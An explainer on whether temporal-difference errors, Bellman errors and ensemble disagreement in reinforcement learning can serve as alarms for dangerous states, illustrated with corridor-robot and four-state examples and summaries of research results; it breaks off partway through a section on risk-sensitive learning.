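# Using prediction errors of a learned value function as signals of dangerous states

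## Value functions, their prediction errors and the idea of a danger signal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Most agents also learn a value function, which predicts how much reward is still to come from the agent's current situation. These predictions are often wrong, and the agent can compute some of the errors as it acts.

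Gehring and Precup (2013), in *Smart Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Absolute Temporal Difference Errors*, proposed using temporal difference errors for safety, by having a cautious agent prefer states where the effects of its actions are easier to predict. Later work extended the idea to other kinds of prediction and other responses, such as stopping or calling a person. A separate line of research instead sends agents towards places where their predictions fail, because they can learn the most there.

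### A robot in a corridor

The introduction to Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook lists the parts of a reinforcement learning system: a policy, a reward signal, a value function and sometimes a model of the environment. For example, a delivery robot travels along a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, to a loading dock at the far end. The square it stands on is the *state*, and a move forward or back is an *action*. Each action earns a numerical *reward*, which is 0 for an ordinary move and 10 for the move from C into the dock, which ends the trip. The *policy* is the rule that picks the action in each state, here "always move forward". The *discount factor*, γ, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, each step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by 0.9.

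The value of a state, V(s), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from that state onward under its policy. It is 10 at C, 0.9 × 10 = 9 at B, and 8.1 at A. Many systems instead learn a value for each action in each state, written Q(s, a). A value function trained alongside a separate policy is called a critic.

The robot has to learn these numbers from experience. It starts from guesses and corrects them with the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

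δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the robot has left, s′ is the state it has reached, and r is the reward it received for the move. The first two terms give a new estimate of the value of s that uses one more step of information, and the last term is the old estimate. The robot then adds αδ to V(s), where the learning rate α sets how much of the gap between the two estimates to close.

Suppose the estimates have settled at their correct values, and then someone spills water on B. The robot skids as it leaves B, receives a reward of −4 for hitting the wall, and still ends up on C. The error is δ = −4 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = −4. With α = 0.1, V(B) drops from 9 to 8.6. On the next trip, this lower estimate gives the move from A to B an error of δ = 0 + 0.9 × 8.6 − 8.1 = −0.36, although nothing has happened at A. Outcomes that are better than predicted also produce errors. On the robot's first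 trip, when every estimate was 0, reaching the dock gave δ = 10, which is larger in magnitude than the error from the crash. Many proposed danger signals use the absolute value |δ|, so they don't distinguish outcomes that are better than predicted from those that are worse.

In his 1988 paper on temporal-difference learning, Sutton traced the method to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which compared its evaluations of successive positions and used the difference to correct the earlier evaluation.

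The TD error is appealing as an alarm because it arrives before the final outcome. Another chapter of the textbook, *Temporal-Difference Learning*, gives the example of a commuter who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute drive. Rain raises the forecast for the whole trip to 40 minutes, a clear highway lowers it to 35, and a slow truck brings it back to 40. The forecast then rises to 43, which is how long the drive takes. The changes in the forecast, +10, −5, +5, +3 and 0, are the TD errors (positive errors are bad here, because the "rewards" are minutes). They add up to 13, the error in the first forecast, so each TD error is the part of that error revealed at that step. In general, the discounted sum of the TD errors equals the error in the first value estimate, as long as the estimates stay fixed during the episode.

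The *Bellman error* is the average of δ over all the outcomes that can follow a given state and action. The *value error* is the gap between the learned value and the true one. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) show that the value error can be large even when the Bellman error is small. They also note that the value error often cannot be measured, because computing the true value takes full knowledge of the environment. They write all these errors with the opposite sign.

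### Three families of signal

The TD error is the easiest signal to obtain, since it needs only a value function, which most agents already have. But it arrives one step late, after the reward and the next state, and an agent can compute it after deployment only if it still receives rewards. Gehring and Precup reduced the delay by also learning the *controllability* of each action in a state, which they define as minus the average of |δ|. An agent can look this up before it acts if it has experience of that state or similar ones. If the floor at B stays wet and the robot skids on half its crossings, V(B) settles at 7. Every crossing then gives a TD error of either −2 or +2, so the Bellman error is 0 and the controllability is −2.

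Forward-model error, often called surprise, requires a different network, one that predicts the next observation, or a compressed code for it, from the present observation and the action. This error also comes one step late, but it requires no reward. It responds to different events than TD error does. A new poster on the corridor wall can produce a large forward-model error and no TD error, while an unexpected penalty that leaves the camera image unchanged does the opposite.

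To measure ensemble disagreement, engineers train several predictors of the same quantity from different random starting weights, sometimes on different subsets of the data, and calculate the spread of their outputs for one input. Plentiful data pulls the predictors towards the same answer, but their initial differences tend to persist where data is missing. The calculation doesn't require an observed outcome, so an agent can use the signal before it acts.

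The predictors can be forward models, as in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019), which uses the variance of their predictions as its signal. *InDRiVE* (2025), a system for autonomous driving, implements both this signal and forward-model error on the same learned features and stored experience. Forward-model error compares a prediction with what happened, rather than with other predictions as the variance does.

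The predictors can also be value functions. In *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025) distinguish "myopic" uncertainty, which concerns only the next reward or state, from value uncertainty, which includes whatever is unknown further along the path. If the robot had never gone beyond C, an ensemble of forward models would agree about the familiar step from A to B. An ensemble of value functions could still disagree at A, because the value of A depends on what lies past C. Ensembles require extra computation because every member needs training. Random network distillation, a related method, requires less. It trains one network to copy the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. The copy is good on familiar inputs and poor on others, so the copying error measures novelty.

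### Ignorance and chance

A prediction can fail because the predictor lacks knowledge or because the outcome is random. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure of both answers, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word. Uncertainty that more data would remove is *ignorance*, or epistemic uncertainty, and the rest is *chance*, or aleatoric uncertainty.

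For value functions, the split between chance and ignorance can be calculated. In *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) measure total uncertainty as the average squared gap between the fresh estimates and the prediction. Chance is the part that would remain even with the best possible prediction, and ignorance is the rest. On the wet floor, the fresh estimate for B is 5 after a skid and 9 otherwise. A robot that still predicts 9 has an average squared gap of (16 + 0)/2 = 8. The best prediction, 7, would leave a gap of 4, so chance accounts for 4 and ignorance for the other 4. Once the robot has learned the right value, its ignorance is 0, but the chance remains, and so do the TD errors of ±2. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues therefore object to a common training method that replays stored experiences more often the larger their |δ|, because it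 can keep returning to random events from which there is nothing left to learn.

The boundary between the two depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that an extra input feature can resolve uncertainty that looked like chance, as a moisture sensor might do for the robot. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, describes a case where all the training data comes from one region, while the answer in a second region depends on a hidden fact. No amount of data from the first region reveals that fact, but a single observation from the second does. Similarly, ten thousand more crossings of a dry floor might teach the robot nothing about ice. Young also proves that under some forms of training, ensemble disagreement shrinks to zero while this kind of ignorance remains in full. This matters for safety because a hazard that never appeared in training can easily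 be a case of it.

### Four meanings of "dangerous"

Claims that a signal detects danger are hard to compare, because authors use the word for at least four different things.

The simplest kind of "danger" is low expected reward. If the robot has to take a long detour and loses a point per step, its value estimate falls, but we wouldn't call the detour unsafe. The value function already measures this kind of "danger", so detecting it doesn't require an error signal.

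High variability means that outcomes swing widely around their average, as on the wet floor. Controllability measures this variability once the values are right, but it can miss disasters that happen reliably. A robot that drove down the same stairwell on every trip, with a correct value function, would have a TD error of zero at every step. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) instead defines risk as the probability of entering an error state, such as a collision. In its grid-world experiments, a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that headed for the goal.

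A state is novel if the agent has little or no experience of it, whether or not it is dangerous. For example, a freshly painted corridor is harmless even if it is new to a robot, while a busy road is dangerous however many times the robot has crossed it.

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) bases its definition of safety on reversibility, meaning whether the agent can get back. It observes that standard exploration methods assume every state can be reached from every other, whereas most physical systems would break before they had explored much. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of 72 papers on safe reinforcement learning, found irreversible risks in 42 of them. However, the formula for δ does not account for whether a step can be undone, and neither do surprise or disagreement. These signals can therefore warn of irreversible harm only where such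 harm tends to coincide with novelty or variability.

An agent can also learn the danger directly, by using temporal-difference methods to estimate the probability of reaching an error state. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) points out that this requires the agent to visit error states repeatedly. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but much less so with a real helicopter.

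### The hope, and the opposite use

In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) observe that showing an agent every possible danger during training would be ideal but is often impractical. Their agents performed perfectly in their training mazes but still walked into lava in new ones. If training cannot cover every danger, an internal signal that an agent's predictions are failing might at least prompt it to slow down, stop or ask for help.

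Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) formalize the idea in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They begin with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent cannot tell on its own which is which. An internal signal cannot identify the better action either, but it can indicate when to ask someone who knows. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent with access to a mentor can learn to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often, even when some errors are permanent. The agent in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) also leaves exploration to a mentor.

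The proof by Plaut and colleagues assumes that the agent can measure how far its current state is from those it has already seen, and that knowledge carries over between nearby states. Agents working from camera images have no such ready-made measure. The signals described above could replace it, but experiments would have to show whether they are good enough.

A warning can also come too late. In the video game CoinRun, as Kenton and colleagues note, an agent that has jumped towards lava cannot save itself in mid-air, so a warning after the jump is useless. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested agents in the same game that asked for help when they were unsure which action to take. The agents asked mostly at the far wall, after they had passed the coin they were supposed to collect. Their signal was uncertainty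 about actions rather than value, but a TD error can also come too late because it can be computed only after the step.

Curiosity methods use the same quantities but steer the agent toward high values instead of away from them. Both *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* and *InDRiVE* reward the agent for visiting states where its models disagree. In *Learning to Explore in Diverse Reward Settings via Temporal-Difference-Error Maximization*, Griesbach and D'Eramo (2025) train a second policy whose only reward is the |δ| of the first. They reason that a large TD error, especially in a deterministic environment, points to something relevant that the agent has not yet learned. Determinism matters because an agent that seeks errors can get stuck where outcomes stay random.

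Gehring and Precup's agent picks the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ωC(s, a), where C is controllability and the weight ω is positive. The positive weight steers the agent away from large prediction errors, while a negative one would make it seek them out, as a curious agent does. The two uses conflict in practice, since an agent that always avoids its errors never collects the data that would correct them.

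### Scoring an alarm

To test a danger signal, researchers usually treat it as an alarm that goes off when the signal exceeds some threshold. The *true-positive rate* is the share of dangerous moments that set off the alarm, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless moments that set it off. Suppose 20 of 1,000 moments come just before an accident, and the alarm sounds for 15 of those and for 98 of the other 980. Its true-positive rate is 75 percent and its false-positive rate is 10 percent.

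Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarizes the signal's performance in one number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous moment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

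The AUROC does not depend on how rare accidents are. In the example, only 15 of the 113 alarms, about 13 percent, come before an accident, but a human supervisor would have to answer all 113. If accidents were ten times rarer and both rates stayed the same, fewer than 2 percent of the alarms would come before an accident.

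## What the mathematics says these signals measure

An alarm based on the TD error can go off because the agent's prediction was wrong or because the outcome was due to chance. Simple algebra separates these two causes and shows that a value function can be badly wrong at a state where its TD error is zero.

### Wrong predictions and chance

Take one action in one state, and write b for its Bellman error, the average of δ over everything that can happen next. Any single TD error equals b plus a deviation from b. Squaring that sum gives

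δ² = b² + 2b(δ − b) + (δ − b)²

Now average over the outcomes. The middle term vanishes, because deviations from an average cancel out. With E for the average and Var for the variance, which is the average squared deviation, this leaves

E[δ²] = b² + Var(δ)

The prediction V(s) is the same whatever happens next, so all the variance in the TD error comes from the target, r + γV(s′). The average squared TD error is therefore the squared Bellman error plus the variance of the target.

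This is the same split into ignorance and chance that Carrasco-Davis and colleagues use, with b² as the ignorance. For the robot that still predicts 9 on the wet floor, b is −2, so b² is 4, the ignorance given in the previous section. *Temporal Difference Learning with Continuous Time and State in the Stochastic Setting* (2022) derives the same formula and explains that practitioners use δ² anyway because estimating b takes many observations from the same state, while δ² can be computed from a single step.

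*Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues, 2023) proves that even with unlimited data, the average of δ² exceeds the average of b² by the variance of the target, unless the environment is deterministic. The researchers wanted to pick the best of many value functions using only logged data. To remove the variance term, they train a second network to predict the target from the state and action, using regression with a squared loss. This network's predictions converge on the average target, so the gap between the value function and the second network estimates b without the random variation in the target.

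In a four-state test environment with adjustable randomness, selection by raw δ² quickly got worse as randomness increased, while selection by the regression method held steady. On four Atari games, Zitovsky and colleagues scored each method from 0 percent for picking the five worst candidates to 100 percent for picking the five best. The regression method scored 95, 81, 69 and 65 percent, and raw δ² scored 87, 64, 60 and 47 percent. The regression method took almost a week per Atari dataset on six data-center GPUs.

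An alarm designer could use this method to stop false alarms on the wet floor. But the second network learns to predict targets that contain V(s′), which comes from the value function being tested, so any error in V(s′) makes the target wrong too.

### Errors that cancel

A Bellman error of zero shows only that neighboring values fit together, and they can do so while all of them are wrong. Fujimoto and colleagues give the exact relation. Write e(s) for the value error, here the true value minus the learned one, so that e is positive when the estimate is too low, just as δ is positive when things go better than predicted. True values have a Bellman error of zero everywhere, so they drop out of the calculation, and

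b(s) = e(s) − γE[e(s′)]

The Bellman error at a state is the value error there minus the discounted average value error at the next state. If both value errors have the same sign, they mostly cancel.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and every learned value is 100 too high. Then e = −100 everywhere, and the Bellman error is −100 + 99 = −1. A second value function is off by only 1 in each state, too high or too low at random. Its average absolute Bellman error is also 1, although its value errors are a hundred times smaller. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that in any environment one can construct a pair of value functions in which the less accurate one has the smaller Bellman error, by as wide a margin as one likes.

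Applying the relation again and again along the agent's path gives

e(s) = E[b(s) + γb(s′) + γ²b(s″) + …]

This is the commuter's sum from the previous section, averaged over possible journeys. It also implies that if the average absolute Bellman error is 1 and γ = 0.99, the average absolute value error must lie between 1/(1 + γ), about 0.5, and 1/(1 − γ), which is 100. The error reaches the upper limit when every state's value is off by the same amount in the same direction, and the lower limit when two states lead to each other and one is overvalued while the other is undervalued. An alarm that triggers on large Bellman errors can therefore miss a huge value error at one state, because that error can be the sum of hundreds of small Bellman errors further along, none of them large enough to cross the threshold.

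Whenever the data lack a step that the policy would take, infinitely many wrong value functions have a Bellman error of zero on all the data. Fujimoto and colleagues describe an environment with two states and no rewards, so all true values are 0. The data contain only the step from the first state to the second. If the learned values are C for the first state and C/γ for the second, then δ = 0 + γ(C/γ) − C = 0, but the first value is wrong by C, which can be any number. If the learned values are instead 0 for the first state and −C/γ for the second, then δ = −C at the first state, even though its value is correct.

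To test whether this happens in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues used five simulated walking and running tasks. They took a fully trained policy for each task and learned its value function in different ways. Bellman residual minimization adjusts all the values to make δ² as small as possible. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) repeatedly moves the values towards targets computed from a frozen earlier copy. Monte Carlo estimation uses the observed returns. The simulator and policy were both deterministic, so δ equaled the Bellman error.

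With a million steps of data from the policy itself, Bellman residual minimization had the lowest Bellman error of the three methods and typically the highest value error. The contrast grew when the data came from noisy versions of the policy. The table gives results for two of the tasks, with value error as a fraction of the average true value. At noise level 0.5, half the actions in the data were random and the rest had noise added.

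| Task and data | Method | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, no noise | Residual minimization | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, no noise | FQE | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.5 | Residual minimization | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.5 | FQE | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, no noise | Residual minimization | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| Humanoid, no noise | FQE | 45.58 | 0.02 |
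| Humanoid, noise 0.5 | Residual minimization | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Humanoid, noise 0.5 | FQE | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the Humanoid task, the noisier data cut the Bellman error of residual minimization to a sixteenth and multiplied its value error by ten.

These comparisons are between whole value functions, whereas an alarm compares different moments under one value function. A smaller experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues comes closer to the alarm's comparison. They trained on one run of 1,000 steps, with no transitions missing, and plotted both errors for every step. In HalfCheetah, residual minimization had an average absolute Bellman error of 0.41 and an average value error of 23.39, while Monte Carlo estimation had 2.76 and 2.75, respectively. Along the run, the size of the Bellman error depended more on whether neighboring value errors had the same sign than on how large they were.

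They did find that Bellman error correlated with value error among value functions trained by the same method and tested on the policy's own data. The correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.99 for residual minimization, and from 0.72 to 0.81 for FQE on every task except Humanoid, where FQE's correlation was 0.11. On data from a slightly noisy policy, however, all five correlations for residual minimization were negative. So a rise in Bellman error may be informative while an agent stays in familiar situations, but an alarm has to work when the agent leaves them.

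Zitovsky and colleagues, writing partly in reply to the case against Bellman errors, prove that low Bellman error implies accurate values if the data cover every action in every state. If each action in each state makes up at least a fraction ψ of the data, the root-mean-square value error is at most the Bellman error divided by √ψ × (1 − γ). This bound is loose. With γ = 0.99 and ψ = 1/10,000, it allows a value error 10,000 times the Bellman error. The two papers agree that the guarantee disappears for a hazard that never appeared in training, because ψ is then 0, as in the two-state example.

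Pooling similar states doesn't fix the measure either. *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) groups states by their predicted value and corrects the error they share, but it cannot recover information that the grouping discards. If a safe ledge and a pit both have a predicted value of 5, and their Bellman errors are +20 and −20, those errors can average to zero, leaving nothing for the method to correct.

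A robot that sees the world through a camera observes only part of the state. *Commit to the Bit* (2026) restates a proof by Sutton and Barto that in such cases no amount of data on features and rewards is enough, in general, to determine the Bellman error or the value error. The proof constructs environments that produce identical data but have different errors.

### Four states, two of them dangerous

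A small example shows what this means for an alarm. With γ = 0.99, consider an agent that can step from each of four states:

- At the *known cliff*, the step gives a reward of −100 and ends the episode. The agent has learned this, and predicts −100.
- At the *lottery*, the step pays +10 or −10 with equal chance and ends the episode. Nothing about it is harmful.
- At the *unseen trap*, the step gives no reward and leads to a place from which there is no escape. The true value is −100. The agent has no data about what lies beyond, and by generalizing from other states it has arrived at V(s) = 5 and V(s′) = 5/0.99.
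- At the *windfall*, the step pays 50 and ends the episode, but the agent still predicts 0.

| State | Learned value | True value | δ | Bellman error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known cliff | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Lottery | 0 | 0 | +10 or −10 | 0 |
| Unseen trap | 5 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Windfall | 0 | 50 | +50 | +50 |

An alarm set to trigger when |δ| exceeds 5 triggers at the lottery and the windfall but not at the cliff or the trap. Every harmless state scores above every dangerous one, so the AUROC is 0, worse than guessing. The windfall stops triggering the alarm once the agent has learned to expect 50, but the lottery continues to trigger it because its average |δ| remains 10 however long the agent plays.

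Counting only negative errors removes the signal from the windfall and from half of the lottery draws, but doesn't help detect the two dangerous states. Replacing δ with an estimate of the Bellman error, using the regression method of Zitovsky and colleagues, removes the lottery's signal completely. It doesn't help at the trap, where the second network would learn to predict a target of 5. The value function already predicts 5 there, so the estimated error would be zero.

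A threshold on the learned value would detect the cliff without any error signal. The remaining case is the trap, where the learned value is mildly attractive and both errors are zero. If the harm arrives as a single reward of about −101 on the next step, δ will then be about −106. This is the largest error in the example, but it occurs when the agent can no longer get out.

The example is deliberately unfavorable to |δ| as a warning signal. A real cliff may have a crumbling edge, where rewards and outcomes start to vary before the agent falls, and |δ| would then give some warning. Whether this happens depends on the environment and can't be determined from the algebra alone.

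### Before the step and after it

Since δ arrives a step late, an earlier warning requires a forecast learned from past errors, such as Gehring and Precup's controllability. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues describe a similar scheme for δ², which uses the ordinary temporal-difference method with δ² in place of the reward and γ² in place of the discount factor:

A(s) ← A(s) + α[δ² + γ²A(s′) − A(s)]

At the lottery, A settles at 100. At a state that leads predictably to the lottery in one step, it settles at 0.98 × 100 = 98, so A also covers variability further ahead. Once the values are correct, A is the variance of the total future reward. Before that, it mixes variance with squared Bellman error, as the split above implies.

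An agent can look up such a forecast before it acts, but the forecast reflects only errors the agent has already made. At the cliff, the forecast would be 0. At the trap, the network would generalize from nearby states, so the forecast would also be close to 0 if those states were uneventful.

Ensemble disagreement is also available before the step, and it doesn't depend on an earlier visit. After enough visits to the cliff and the lottery, the members' estimates converge on the average outcome, so the signal is low there. No member has relevant data for the trap, so their estimates there may differ. This is the only signal considered so far that could flag the trap in time, and whether it does depends on how the members come to differ.

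### How an ensemble comes to disagree

Much of the work on value ensembles builds on *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016). A DQN, or deep Q-network, is a neural network that learns Q(s, a). As *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (2018) describes it, the bootstrapped version has several outputs, called heads, each with its own random starting weights and estimate of Q. Each head learns from targets computed with an older copy of itself, and a random mask attached to each stored experience determines which heads learn from it. The agent picks one head at the start of each episode and follows it to the end, which makes its exploration more consistent than choosing single actions at random would.

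The name comes from the bootstrap in statistics, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. However, *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* notes that performance in the original experiments didn't depend on the probability used in the masks. This suggests that the heads differed more because of their random starting weights than because of their different data.

Resampling has a basic limit, which Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) point out in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*: it gives no uncertainty beyond what the observed data contain. If an agent has only ever received rewards of 0, every resampled dataset consists of zeros, and every member can learn to predict 0 everywhere, including at the trap. Their remedy is to add to each member a random network that never trains:

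Qₖ(s, a) = fₖ(s, a) + λPₖ(s, a)

Here fₖ is the trainable part of member k, Pₖ is its fixed random network, called a prior, and λ sets the prior's strength. Where there are data, training pushes fₖ to cancel out Pₖ. Elsewhere, training doesn't force this cancellation, so the members differ. *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Operator Networks using Randomized Priors* (2022) applies the method to engineering problems and describes the fixed networks as the source of the uncertainty.

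With priors, the members are likely to disagree at the trap, but the amount of disagreement depends on λ, which an engineer chose, and on how far the trap lies from the training data. It does not depend on what the trap contains, so an unvisited windfall at the same distance would produce the same spread.

An ensemble can also measure chance separately from ignorance if each member predicts the whole distribution of future reward. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that the total variance of such an ensemble's outputs splits into variance between members, which measures ignorance, and variance within their averaged distribution, which measures chance. In the lottery, each member of a well-trained ensemble would predict −10 and +10 with equal probability, so the variance within the distribution would be 100 and the variance between members would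 be 0.

The choice of training targets affects disagreement just as much. In the corridor from the previous section, suppose that two members have values of 4 and 16 at C because neither has data on what comes after it. Their mean is 10 and their standard deviation is 6. If each learns from its own target, with γ = 0.9, they learn 3.6 and 14.4 at B. The standard deviation there is 5.4, so the uncertainty about what lies beyond C has spread back to B. Many algorithms instead train all members on one cautious target, such as the mean minus the standard deviation, here 10 − 6 = 4. Given enough data on the step from B to C, both members then learn 3.6 at B, which is suitably low but leaves no disagreement there.

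*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) analyzes this choice for agents that learn from a fixed dataset and should therefore avoid actions whose value is uncertain. It reports that shared cautious targets are the most common choice in the literature and shows that they can raise value estimates they are meant to lower. The analysis covers very wide neural networks, whose learned values can be written down exactly. With independent targets, the deduction for uncertainty is a standard deviation of errors carried back along the agent's path, so it always lowers the estimate. With shared targets, the training first takes the standard deviation and then carries it back through a matrix of similarities between states. Entries in that matrix can be negative, so the deduction can become an increase. In 221 of 1,000 simulations with random data and linear models, shared targets raised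 the value of at least one state.

In simulated mazes where a four-legged robot earns a reward only at the goal, agents with independent targets scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two hardest tasks, against 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method that Ghasemipour and colleagues compared. Versions with shared targets differed by only two lines of code but failed completely in the mazes. On the first of these tasks, cutting the ensemble from 64 members to 4 lowered the score from 72.6 to 46.8. Designs that need less computation, including one whose members share most of a network but have separate heads, were unreliable in the mazes and failed with most settings.

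These scores measure how well the agents reached their goals, so they test disagreement as a danger signal only indirectly. They are still a reason for caution about using the gap between the two critics that many standard agents already have. Those critics are trained on a shared target based on the smaller of their two estimates, and sharing a target removes much of the information about later steps that the gap should contain.

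Ensemble members can also grow alike unintentionally. In *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity*, Sheikh and Bölöni (2020) trained two networks of different sizes to reproduce a sine wave, with different starting weights, batch sizes and learning rates. By a standard measure, the similarity of their outputs rose from 0 percent before training to 98 percent afterwards. Sheikh and Bölöni then followed a two-member ensemble as it learned a simple video game called Catcher. The members were less alike at episodes 500 and 2,000, when the agent did well, and most alike at episodes 1,000 and 3,000, when it did worst.

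Two networks that have both learned the right answer should agree, so the sine wave result is less alarming than it looks. Agreement is dangerous where neither network has any data, and that experiment did not examine this case. In the game, the ensemble members also shared a target, which may have helped to make them alike. To keep the members different, Sheikh and Bölöni reward them for having weights of different overall size. One of their formulas for this is the Gini coefficient, a measure of income inequality. The best versions at least doubled the score in one game and raised it by at least half in another. But two networks with very different weights can still give the same wrong value for a trap that neither has seen.

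### Disagreement about the TD error

Instead of comparing the members' values, one can compare their TD errors. Flennerhag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Difference Uncertainties as a Signal for Exploration*, take a step that the agent has already made, compute a TD error for each member,

δₖ = r + γQₖ(s′, a′) − Qₖ(s, a)

and use the standard deviation of these errors, σ, as their signal. The reward and the next state are the same for all members, so the luck of that particular step drops out. When the lottery pays +10, every well-trained member has a δ of +10. The TD error is large, but σ is 0.

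The method addresses a weakness in value ensembles. The spread of the values at one state is right only if it matches the spread that follows from all the future states, most of which the agent hasn't seen. Flennerhag and colleagues prove that common network designs cannot achieve this in general. If the last layer has n features and there are more than n state-action pairs whose average value changes from one step to the next, the estimates are biased. Comparing TD errors reduces the problem because a bias that persists from one state to the next largely cancels. If the ensemble's average value is off by a constant c, its average TD error is off by only (γ − 1)c, so with γ = 0.99 a bias of 100 in the values becomes a bias of −1 in the TD errors. If the biases and the true values are the same at both ends of the step, the bias in the variance shrinks to (1 − γ)² of its size, or one ten-thousandth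 for the same γ. For certain other ratios between the biases at the two ends, it disappears. The bias need not be constant for TD errors to reduce it, but it must keep the same sign and cannot grow to much more than twice its size in a single step.

This is the same cancellation that Fujimoto and colleagues warn about. It is useful here, but it can also make an alarm miss unfamiliar states. Suppose that one member values every state in an unfamiliar region 50 above the two members' mean, and the other values it 50 below. The standard deviation of their values is 50. Inside the region, their TD errors deviate from the mean by only 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, so the standard deviation of the errors, σ, is 0.5, and an alarm based on it would probably not go off. The spread of the values would be a better warning there.

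Another limitation is that an agent cannot consult σ before acting, because σ depends on a completed step. Flennerhag and colleagues therefore train a second set of value functions on the reward plus a bonus, which is a multiple of σ. These predict where σ will be high, so the agent can go there and collect data. The researchers keep the two sets separate because training the first set on the bonus would create a loop in which uncertainty raises the reward, which in turn raises the uncertainty.

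Flennerhag and colleagues' main test is Deep Sea, a grid in which only one of 2ᴺ policies earns any positive reward, where N, the grid's width, ranges from 10 to 50. A random version adds, with probability 1/N, bad moves from which the agent cannot recover within the episode. Of the seven methods compared, only theirs came close to the optimum in both versions. The bootstrapped DQN did well in the deterministic grid and much worse in the random one. When they replaced the spread of the TD errors with the spread of the values and changed nothing else, performance fell. Random priors were essential in Deep Sea, where even large bonuses couldn't make up for their absence. On seven hard Atari games, the method improved the average score by 30 percent over the baselines, and priors gave no significant improvement. All these tests measure how quickly a signal leads an agent to what it has yet to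 learn, whether or not that is dangerous.

### Errors that every member shares

The algebra at the start of this section also applies to an ensemble. Write V₁ to V_K for the members' values at a state, V̄ for their mean and V* for the true value. Then

average of (Vₖ − V*)² = (V̄ − V*)² + average of (Vₖ − V̄)²

The left side measures the members' error. The last term measures their disagreement, which anyone can compute. The remaining term is the error of their mean, which requires the true value to compute.

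Suppose four members give the unseen trap values of 12, 8, 2 and −2. Their mean is 5 and their variance is 29, a standard deviation of about 5.4. The true value is −100, so the squared error of the mean is 105² = 11,025, and the average squared error of the members is 11,054. Their disagreement, measured by the variance, accounts for less than 0.3 percent of that average. If all four had given a value of 5, their mean would have had the same error and their variance would have been zero.

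Larger ensembles do not solve this. Adding members makes the estimate of the spread more precise, which the maze results suggest can be useful, but it does not change the error of the mean. That error comes from what the members share, such as gaps in the data, the network design, the training targets or a faulty reward signal. A similar problem arises with language models when several reward models make the same mistakes.

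Carrasco-Davis and colleagues recognize the difficulty. They point out that members with identical starting weights have a variance of zero whatever their error, and that the architecture or the learning rule can cause a similar collapse more gradually. Their own measure of ignorance therefore adds the squared gap between the ensemble's mean and the latest target:

total = (target − V̄)² + disagreement + estimated chance

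The extra term works where the target adds new information. At the windfall, an ensemble whose members all predict 0 would have a gap of 50² = 2,500 on its first visit. At the trap, the reward is 0, so the target depends entirely on the ensemble's own incorrect values at s′. If the members' mean at s′ is 5/0.99, the target is 5, which equals their mean prediction at the trap, so the gap is zero.

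The only remaining signal for a trap like this one is the disagreement that random starting weights and priors produce in unfamiliar states. To detect the trap, an engineer would have to set the threshold below a standard deviation of 5.4, and the alarm would then also go off at every harmless state that is equally unfamiliar. The number of false alarms would depend on how many such states the agent meets.

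## Experiments that steer exploring agents away from unpredictable states

In much of the early work on cautious agents, researchers used prediction errors, or related measures of unpredictability, to change what the agent learned or which action it picked while it was still exploring. These methods did not rely on someone responding to an alarm. The experiments measure both what caution prevents and how it hinders learning, since an agent that avoids too much never learns its task.

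### Giving bad surprises more weight

Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, make an agent cautious with a small change to the learning rule. They multiply every positive TD error by 1 − κ and every negative one by 1 + κ before using it to adjust a value, where κ is between −1 and 1. The agent learns in the ordinary way when κ is 0, avoids risk when κ is positive, and seeks risk when κ is negative.

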